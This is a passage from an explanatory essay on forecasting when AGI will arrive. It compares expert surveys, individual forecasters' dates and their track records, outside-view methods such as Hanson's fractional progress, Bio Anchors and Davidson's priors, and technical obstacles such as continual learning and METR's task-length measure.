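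That leaves 20% for every year after 2100, including the possibility that AGI never comes. How much of it belongs to later centuries depends on why AGI hasn't arrived by 2100. If the annual hazard stays at about 2%, only about 1% remains by 2226. If the 20% reflects the view that AGI is impossible or extraordinarily hard, almost all of it remains. Panelists' beliefs probably fall somewhere in between, since 74 years of failure would be good evidence that the problem is very hard. Ord's forecast gives a similar answer. His 80% interval ends in 2126, so he puts 10% on later dates.

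The LEAP question is also difficult to interpret because it asks what the panel will agree on. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by a decade of arguments over the definition, should answer 2050. Readers have already misunderstood LEAP questions of this type. The Forecasting Research Institute reported predictions of what panelists would say as if they were ordinary probabilities, then corrected its report after critics objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

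A single median also doesn't show how much the panelists disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the spread in the panel's forecasts on all subjects came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a well-informed expert's honest range therefore reflects only about half of the uncertainty.

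### Individual forecasters

Well-known forecasters cover a range of about 20 years, but they are not all forecasting the same thing:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, meaning one system that passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
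| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system, with harder tests | October 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
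| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has changed his estimate fastest. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, in May 2026 he expected it around 2030 or slightly sooner, and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. The latest date he thought likely moved about six years earlier in ten months. He also admitted that he sometimes uses urgent language so that governments and economists will take AGI seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates as partly advocacy. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

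Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from many volunteers. Forethought reproduces a graph in which the site's average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. The site's forecast date for weakly general AI has since moved later, even though AI systems were passing other tests earlier than expected. This may be partly because the question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including learning an old Atari game from a limited amount of play, and AI companies have little to gain from attempting that combination.

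Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has also moved his forecast later. In 2023 his median for AI able to replace 99% of remote workers was 2027. In early 2026 his median for AI at the level of top experts was 2030. Both dates were four years away when he gave them. The second milestone is harder, so the comparison is not exact, but Ord also observes that Kokotajlo's distribution has shifted later since 2023. Erdil's has shifted earlier. Kokotajlo, the best-known optimist, and Erdil, one of the best-known sceptics, are still 15 years apart, but new evidence has brought them closer together without proving either right.

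### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He included his own, some of which he made as a member of the LEAP panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
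| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Surveyed AI researchers: about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 |
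| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: little effect by now | Little effect |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other panelists', so the typical panelist was even further off. By his account, superforecasters and the general public were the most cautious, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were usually too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* similarly concludes that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

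Other sources support most of Todd's figures, with some qualifications. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, revised it in June 2026 after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems, so the 94% score and the forecasts made in 2025 are for different versions of the test. The score rose by more than 50 percentage points in nine months, and the revision could explain only a few of them. In August 2026, the press reported revenue above $65 billion a year for Anthropic and above $40 billion for OpenAI, which fits Todd's total.

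The mathematics result needs more caution. The 2024 survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have not finished checking the proof, and Todd warns that full validation could take years. In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same model. Computers have checked many of the proofs, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

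If the Navier–Stokes proof is right, something the surveyed researchers expected to take about 30 years took less than two. Their ratio of actual to forecast time would be about 0.06, close to Wilbur Wright's. Other forecasters were only somewhat less surprised. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. One surprise is weak evidence against a 7% forecast, since about one in 14 events given those odds should happen. It counts for more here because the same forecasters were also too cautious about easier mathematics.

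### AI 2027 and the company leaders

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. It became the best-known forecast that critics thought absurdly fast. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, the scenario's December 2027 events would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

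The group graded its own forecasts. The early part of the scenario was the easiest to get right because it mostly continued existing trends. The later part depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and a good score up to 2026 is only weak evidence that this will happen. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would make $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic had already passed $65 billion.

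When company leaders say that something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18. This multiplies their predicted waits by one to three, less than the factor of four from the famous failures of the 1950s and 1960s. Applying the rule to Hassabis's two to three years gives a range from 2028 to 2035, close to what he was saying in December 2025. But the rule comes from short forecasts about products and tests over 18 months, and nobody has tested it on AGI.

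### Does being late on tests mean being late on AGI?

Todd's misses were not independent, although he lists them separately. AI progress sped up in 2024, and at the start of 2025 forecasters could not tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so his forecasts for mathematics, programming and several other measures were all wrong in the same direction. Counting them as five or six separate failures would exaggerate how much can be learned from them, because they are closer to a single failure to predict that the faster trend would last.

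A second mistake was about how test scores rise. A model that improves at a steady rate usually gains few points at first, then many, then few again as it nears 100%. Moving from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as moving from 10% to 20%, because the odds of a correct answer roughly double each time. Todd and others often expected steady gains in points, so they expected 10% to become 12% rather than 20%. Because scores rise quickly in the middle of the range, a modest error about timing can look like a huge error about the score. The misses should therefore be measured in years, and Todd's worst miss on FrontierMath was a little over three years.

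How much such an error should change an AGI forecast depends on whether one applies it as a fixed number of years or as a proportion of the wait. If LEAP experts' forecasts are always three years too late, their AGI date of 2050 becomes 2047. If they overestimate every wait by a factor of four, as Todd roughly did for FrontierMath, a 24-year wait becomes six years and the date becomes 2032. The record of forecasts about tests can't show which correction is right, because none of those forecasts covered more than about five years.

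There are good reasons to expect forecasts of AGI to be less wrong than forecasts of test results. Companies choose tests as targets and train for them, and today's methods work best on problems with checkable answers. AGI, on most definitions, requires AI to be good at everything, so its date depends on the last ability AI gains. A forecaster could give dates that are far too late for the first 90% of those abilities and still be right about the rest. The last abilities they needed delayed driverless cars in the same way. The forecasters who watched most closely also did not all bring their AGI dates forward as AI did better on the tests. Kokotajlo's moved later, and the LEAP experts still gave 2050 in the spring of 2026, when many of these forecasting errors were already known.

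On the other hand, the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have moved their dates earlier twice in a row, and a forecaster who expects to do so again should move her date now. Two revisions are too few to establish a pattern, especially as the date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. But the 2024 respondents answered before nearly all of the progress that Todd describes, and they were wrong by decades about mathematics. It would be surprising if the same people still answered 2042 today. A reasonable adjustment is to move the survey dates some years earlier but keep most of the probability they give to much later dates, because the test results don't rule out a last obstacle that takes a long time to overcome.

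Over the past two years, AI's capabilities advanced sooner than forecasters expected. Todd found that AI-assisted work spread, and AI companies' revenue grew, faster than most panelists expected. GDP and employment have not visibly changed, but most forecasters had predicted this, so the common summary that AI's effects came late is not quite right. Only people who had promised an economic upheaval by now were too early. Revenue could grow this fast without visibly changing GDP because $100 billion a year is less than a tenth of 1% of the world economy.

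Those correct predictions about the economy are also weak evidence of skill. A 2025 forecast that GDP would look normal in 2026 could be wrong only if something extraordinary happened within a year, and people who expect the upheaval in 2030 would have made the same forecast as people who expect it in 2080. They disagree about employment and growth in the 2030s, and those forecasts can't be checked yet.

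## Can past rates of progress tell us how far away advanced AI is?

A forecaster can try to calculate when advanced AI will arrive from how far AI has come and how long that took, rather than asking people for a date. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, did this and concluded that human-level AI is probably centuries away. Other forecasters have ignored past progress and looked at how many years researchers have tried and failed to build such AI, or listed everything that still has to go right. These methods have produced some of the longest timelines that anyone has defended with numbers, but modest changes to the assumptions can shorten them by centuries.

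### Hanson's division

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, without noticeably speeding up. He had done AI research at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI and compared the talks with the field he remembered. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed with his estimate.

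If 20 years of work covers 10% of the distance to human-level AI, covering the whole distance at the same pace takes 20 / 0.10 = 200 years, of which 180 remain. If it covers 5%, the total is 400 years, of which 380 remain. Hanson concluded that, at the current pace, reaching human level would probably take another century or more, and possibly "a great many centuries".

Over the next five years, he put the same question to experts he met at talks and workshops. He asked them to judge their field as people had conceived of it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can find some newly defined area where progress has been spectacular. These are some of the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*:

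| Subfield | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not recorded |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | Not recorded |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
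| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster |
| Explanations that humans understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not recorded |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a median wait of 372 years from 2020 for the full set of about 15 experts, which puts human-level AI in 2392. An estimate in 2012 that the field had come 5% of the way in the previous 20 years gives the same figure, because the whole distance would take 400 years at that rate and 28 of them had passed by 2020.

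AI Impacts also asked this question in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The same arithmetic applied to 107 of their answers gave 36 years, or 2056. Much of the difference from Hanson's result seems to come from the researchers' experience. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied a wait of 24 years, while answers from those with at least 20 years implied 142. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight people, but Hanson interviewed only people with that much experience.

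The veterans may have estimated longer waits because most of the progress was recent. Someone who joined in 2010 had seen only the fast years, while someone who joined in 1990 was averaging them with two slow decades. Hanson's preferred explanation is that newcomers are too easily impressed. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people with long experience can look at a triumph such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and list the simplifications that made the problem easier. He still thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

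The fractions seem to have been rough impressions, whichever explanation is right. Estimates from researchers who judged machine learning as a whole implied that human level was 32 years away, while estimates from those who judged a narrow part of it implied 44 years. The whole field can't reach human level before its parts do, so the first figure should have been longer.

### Does each percentage point take equally long?

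Hanson's division works only if the last 5% takes as long as the first. Two-thirds of the researchers in the 2016 survey thought progress in their subfield was accelerating, and so did four of the nine people in Hanson's sample who answered that question. Even moderate acceleration greatly shortens the estimate. If a field covers 5% of the distance in its first 20 years and its speed doubles every 20 years, it needs about 68 more years, instead of the 380 it would need at a constant speed. If its speed doubles every ten years, it needs about 39.

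Progress is also hard to measure, because nobody knows what 5% of the distance to human-level ability would look like. About 99% of the time since the first nervous systems evolved had passed when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but few people would say that a chimpanzee is 99% of the way to a physicist's level of ability.

A steady 5% every 20 years also has absurd implications for computers. As chips got cheaper and the economy grew, the computing power that researchers could afford rose roughly a thousandfold between 1992 and 2012. If a thousandfold increase covers 5% of the distance, another 372 years at that pace would require nearly 19 more such increases, or a factor of about 10⁵⁶. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and multiplying that by this factor gives roughly 10⁷⁹ operations. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could power only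 about 10⁵⁵ elementary steps on a conventional computer at the theoretical limit of efficiency. Human brains run on about 20 watts, so the later percentage points must require far less computation than this.

Hanson could answer that a lack of ideas, rather than computing power, limits progress. But he has also suggested that many better algorithms can be found only when hardware improves, which makes the two limits hard to separate.

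### What happened to those subfields after 2016?

Kautz's estimate of 10% for language implied progress of about 0.5% a year, with another 180 years of work to go. At that rate, the field should have advanced by 3.5% between his answer in 2016 and the release of GPT-4 in 2023. In those seven years, computers went from answering questions clumsily to holding long conversations, summarising documents and passing professional exams. How much of the distance that covered is debatable, but it was clearly much more than 3.5%. Kautz had noticed that progress was accelerating, but Hanson used a constant rate in his calculation.

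The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote one-sentence descriptions of short videos. Human judges rated 27% of these descriptions as true and 8% as describing something important in the video. Commercial AI models now answer detailed questions about videos.

Analogical reasoning is a more disputed case. In 2023, psychologists in California reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. Mitchell, who had given Hanson the 5% estimate, then showed with a colleague that the models did much worse when the problems used an alphabet in an unfamiliar order, while people still did well. Newer models have done far better on abstract puzzles, so the rate of progress she estimated also now looks much too slow as a guide to the following decade.

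The robotics estimates have held up better. Robots can pick up many more kinds of object than they could in 2016, but none can handle everything in an ordinary kitchen as well as human hands can. Timothy Meese, another of Hanson's respondents, studied early visual processing in humans, so his 5% estimate was more about brain science than about what machines can do.

The method failed badly for language partly because it treated AI's subfields as separate. Researchers judged each subfield by the progress of its own techniques, but large neural networks trained on text and images then improved several subfields at once. Hanson's estimates remain more relevant to physical work, where progress has been slower, but they now give little reason to expect AI that works only with words, images and code to take centuries.

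### Distance measured in computing power

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, chose a measurable unit, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In a 2020 draft report usually called Biological Anchors, she estimated how many operations a transformative model might need and when somebody could afford them. One low estimate came from the computation a human brain does while growing up. The highest was the total computation done by all animals with neurons throughout evolution, which *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* examines in detail.

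Evolution produced intelligence without aiming for it, so engineers who could repeat that much trial and error should be able to produce it too. Cotra's central estimate for this "evolution anchor" was about 10⁴¹ operations, roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ times the number used to train GPT-3. If affordable computing power grew a thousandfold every 20 years, closing the gap would take about 117 years, until 2137. Cotra expected faster progress because companies would spend more and algorithms would improve. Her forecast had a median of about 2050, but it extended well into the next century, partly because she gave the evolution anchor about a tenth of the weight.

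The evolution anchor is not a firm upper limit, because it counts the activity of neurons but leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which natural selection depended on. However, engineers can aim directly at intelligence, so they should need far fewer attempts than evolution did.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her dates earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now thought that less capable systems could be transformative and that training on short tasks might be enough, and progress had been faster than she expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, credits her with foreseeing the gains from larger models but says her original report's central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. That forecast was also too late, but by much less than Hanson's,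 and her unit made it easier to see which assumptions needed to change.

### Counting the years of failure

Hanson told AI Impacts that if AI arrived in one sudden leap, an average wait of two centuries would mean a one-in-200 chance every year, including next year. He thinks that overstates the near-term risk, because most innovation consists of many small steps and we can tell that we are not close. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, deliberately left out any judgement of how close we are. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if she had been isolated since 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. By AGI he meant programs able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

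Davidson began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the proportion of successes. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten, which is too high for the start of an ambitious research project.

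His solution is to add more imaginary failures. Let *p* be the chance of success in the very first year. An imaginary record of 1/*p* years with one success has the right proportion, since one divided by 1/*p* is *p*. After *m* real years of failure, the record contains one success in *m* + 1/*p* years, so the chance of success next year is

1 / (*m* + 1/*p*)

To find the chance over a longer period, write *N* for *m* + 1/*p* and multiply the chances of failure in each of the next *k* years:

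(*N* − 1)/*N* × *N*/(*N* + 1) × … × (*N* + *k* − 2)/(*N* + *k* − 1) = (*N* − 1)/(*N* + *k* − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves a chance of success within *k* years of *k*/(*N* + *k* − 1).

Davidson's central estimate of *p* is 1/300. With 70 failed years from 1956 to 2026, *N* is 370. The chance of AGI by 2100, which is 74 years away, is 74/443, or about 17%. The chance within 200 years is 200/569, or about 35%. The table shows how much these results depend on *p*.

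| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2100 | AGI within 200 years | Median wait from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 51% | 74% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 38% | 63% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 30% | 54% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 17% | 35% | 369 years |
| 1/1,000 | 6% | 16% | 1,069 years |

The median wait is always *N* − 1 years, so it can never be shorter than the 70 years already spent. This version of the method therefore gives a long timeline however optimistic its user was in 1956. With *p* = 1/300, the median is 369 years, which is almost the same as the 372 years from Hanson's survey. The match is a coincidence, and neither figure supports the other, because the two calculations share no evidence.

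Davidson based *p* on several comparisons. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. The list left out failures, so he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which gives a *p* of 1/300. Well-known mathematical conjectures had roughly a 1/170 chance of being solved in any year. Inventions that change society as much as AGI might are rare, which suggested an upper limit of about 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought any *p* from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable.

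### Counting researchers and computers instead

Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so Davidson tried measuring effort by the total years of work by AI researchers instead of by calendar years. He counted each 1% increase in that total as one attempt. He assumed that a research effort normally grows by 4.3% a year and estimated from the growth in published papers that AI research was growing by about 11%. At those rates, AI was getting about two and a half times as many attempts each year as a typical field. This raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

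He then counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest model as an attempt. Computing power had grown even faster than the number of researchers, and his central estimate for 2036 rose to 15%. Part of the rise came from giving even odds to a later starting date, because he thought attempts made before computers were powerful enough should hardly count as failures.

Davidson gave each of the three ways of counting 30% of the initial weight and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). The full distribution in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) has a median later than 2100.

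Repeated failures raise the 10% probability of impossibility much more if the forecaster was optimistic at the start. With *p* = 1/300, 70 failures raise it only to about 12%, because that forecaster expected a long wait anyway. With Laplace's rule, they raise it to 89%. *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a similar example to argue against starting from Laplace's rule.

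Davidson based his computing results partly on the cautious assumption that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. That assumption already needs changing, because OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more. In one of Davidson's calculations, raising the figure to $100 billion increases the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 13%. More spending means more attempts, although each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed.

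A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless because there is no clear first attempt at AGI to assign a probability to. Davidson can partly answer this by choosing *p*, the probability that the first attempt succeeds, to give a sensible chance of success over the first few decades. It then hardly matters whether an attempt lasts a month or a year. However, the choice of a sensible chance still rests on a few loosely similar cases.

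His most useful finding is that the past failure to build AGI is only weak evidence that it is far away. With *p* = 1/300, seven decades without AGI lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. Someone who now gives AGI almost no chance this century therefore needs strong reasons, apart from that failure, to have thought it extremely difficult before anyone tried.

Davidson's result is also only a starting point, and people should adjust it for what they know about AI. In 2021 he thought his near-term probabilities were too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Now the evidence his result leaves out more plausibly raises the probability of AGI than lowers it. If the progress since 2020 is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't, the 17% rises to 67%. Nobody can measure that factor, but ten doesn't seem too high after the results of the past few years.

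### A chain of ten steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) asked what would have to happen for AI to do nearly all human work for $25 an hour or less by 2043, rather than extrapolating from past progress. They estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI, so neither was dismissive of the technology.

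| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause a fatal delay | 70% |
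| AI itself does not cause one | 90% |
| War does not cause one | 70% |
| Pandemics do not cause one | 90% |
| Economic depression does not cause one | 95% |

The technical and industrial steps multiply to 1.1%, the chance of avoiding all the delays is 38%, and the whole chain comes to 0.4%.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the steps are correlated. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy or hard. Each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 55% chance overall, and multiplying five of those gives 5%. But the chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because every success makes it more likely that the problem is easy. A forecaster who accounted for this would give the first step 55%, the second 77% and the others close to 90%, assuming in each case that the earlier steps had succeeded.

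Sanders replied that their estimates already accounted for earlier successes. If he hadn't assumed those successes, he would have given the growth in chip production a probability much lower than 46%. But people find it hard to imagine a world where several unlikely things have already happened. One reader pointed out that a war over Taiwan would matter much less if chip production had already grown massively, since less of it would depend on the island. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that their estimate for war might be too pessimistic.

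Another objection is that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more intelligent AI can manage with clumsier robots. A commenter whom Sanders addressed as Paul compared the chain to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above average. The true chance is one in two, but this method gives one in 32. Sanders answered that they had considered a wide range of possible computing needs. That helps with the trade-off between algorithms and chips, but a list of separate hurdles still tends to undercount the ways success at one can make up for failure at another.

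The chain also included events that might delay AGI but none that might unexpectedly hasten it. One reader added three: an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI. He gave each a 5% chance of putting the world back on course for AGI by 2043. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 14.2%. Sanders accepted that including such events was "very reasonable". Even if each had only a 1% chance, the overall probability would be about 3%, eight times the original figure.

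Multiplying the probabilities of many steps also gives a low result even when every step seems likely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%, and the steps would need to average about 93% for the total to reach 50%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. One commenter defended the method by noting that companies use it successfully to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, but those companies have data on every stage, and every buyer has to pass through all of them.

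Sanders argued that the low result reflected uncertainty, and that critics needed much more confidence to reach a high one. This argument holds only if the uncertainties are largely independent. If they all depend on whether AI is generally easy or hard, someone can be unsure about every step without being nearly certain that at least one will fail.

Changing a single estimate affects the result far less than including the additional routes to success. For example, the 16% estimate for running costs depended on how much computation a human brain does. Sanders said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. The final answer would still be below 1%.

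A low chance by 2043 also doesn't imply a very long wait. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a demanding definition and expected substantially higher chances after that year. Failure at most of their steps would delay advanced AI by years or decades, since wars end, economies recover and companies can build more factories. A wait of centuries would require a much harder obstacle, most plausibly an ability that no known algorithm can supply.

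## What technical problems could hold AI back for decades?

People who expect long timelines usually argue that today's AI lacks certain abilities and that nobody knows how to supply them by making models larger. They most often name learning from few examples, learning on the job, reliability over long pieces of work, and physical skill. Some think language models are the wrong kind of system. Even if all these sceptics are mistaken, progress could slow because companies run short of data, chips, electricity or money. Few people who expect long timelines believe that the human brain does something no machine could ever do. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) broadly shares the view he calls responsible scepticism, which he says requires rejecting that belief.

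### Learning from few examples

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said in a November 2025 interview that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people. If he is right, AI will remain weak wherever examples are scarce, such as in new science, rare emergencies and the habits of a particular firm.

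In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this weakness. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but language models failed nearly all the puzzles for about five years. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 98% of them for 52 cents per puzzle.

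The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Players are given small games without instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve every game, but the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on 3 September Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

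A harness is the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. The foundation's Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so Astra's 62.7% on it is the score to compare with Opus 5's 30%. The foundation's Provider Adapter harness also let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing its context, which is the material a model can take into account at one time. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores comes from the change of harness, not from progress over time. It suggests that Astra could infer the rules of nearly every game, and that much of its remaining difficulty was keeping track of what it had already found out.

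When Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the test's hardest problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that 14 months later, in September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set and then solved the only problem that no AI had solved. Two months after that, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams reports that others have verified the proof independently. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

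A model couldn't have copied that proof from its training data, because no earlier proof existed. These results don't show that AI learns as efficiently as a child. Astra had trained on an enormous amount of other material before it played its first ARC game, and companies can train their models on similar games. But a sceptic now has to explain why inefficient training should matter so much when the trained model can pick up new rules quickly and solve problems no one else had solved.

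### Learning on the job

Language models don't normally keep learning on the job as people do. A new accountant makes mistakes, her manager corrects them, and within six months she knows which clients pay late and which figures the board cares about. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stop changing when training ends. The model can use a correction while it is in its context, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this inability to keep learning is the main reason AI hasn't replaced more office workers, however well it does on tests.

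Companies can't easily give models long-term memory by updating the weights after every conversation. Training a neural network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, and a firm that serves millions of customers can't let one customer's corrections change everyone's model. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, pointed out that the tests AI kept passing were all ones an employer could have given a new hire in her first five minutes. Its author knew of no argument that larger models trained on more text would acquire long-term memory.

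The usual workaround is to let the model write notes and read them later. Notes can store facts about clients, but it is less clear that they can store a skill. Nobody learns to play the violin by reading previous students' notes. Companies also retrain their models often, so a model's general knowledge is rarely far out of date. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But this retraining doesn't teach a model how a particular firm works.

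Astra's near-perfect score with OpenAI's context features gives reason to expect more from such workarounds, although an ARC game is much shorter than a career. Continual learning looks more like a hard engineering problem than a mystery, because researchers already have several partial solutions and strong commercial reasons to improve them. It could easily delay AGI by five or ten years, but a delay of several decades would require all the partial solutions to stop improving well short of what a competent employee can do.

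### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how well AI copes with longer work. Its researchers pay skilled programmers and specialists in machine learning and security to attempt a set of tasks, and record how long the successful attempts take. They then run an AI agent six times on each task and estimate how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve they fit has roughly this form:

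*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (METR calls this the 50% time horizon), and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish much faster than the humans did.

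The first five horizons in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by the news site The Information.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
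| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

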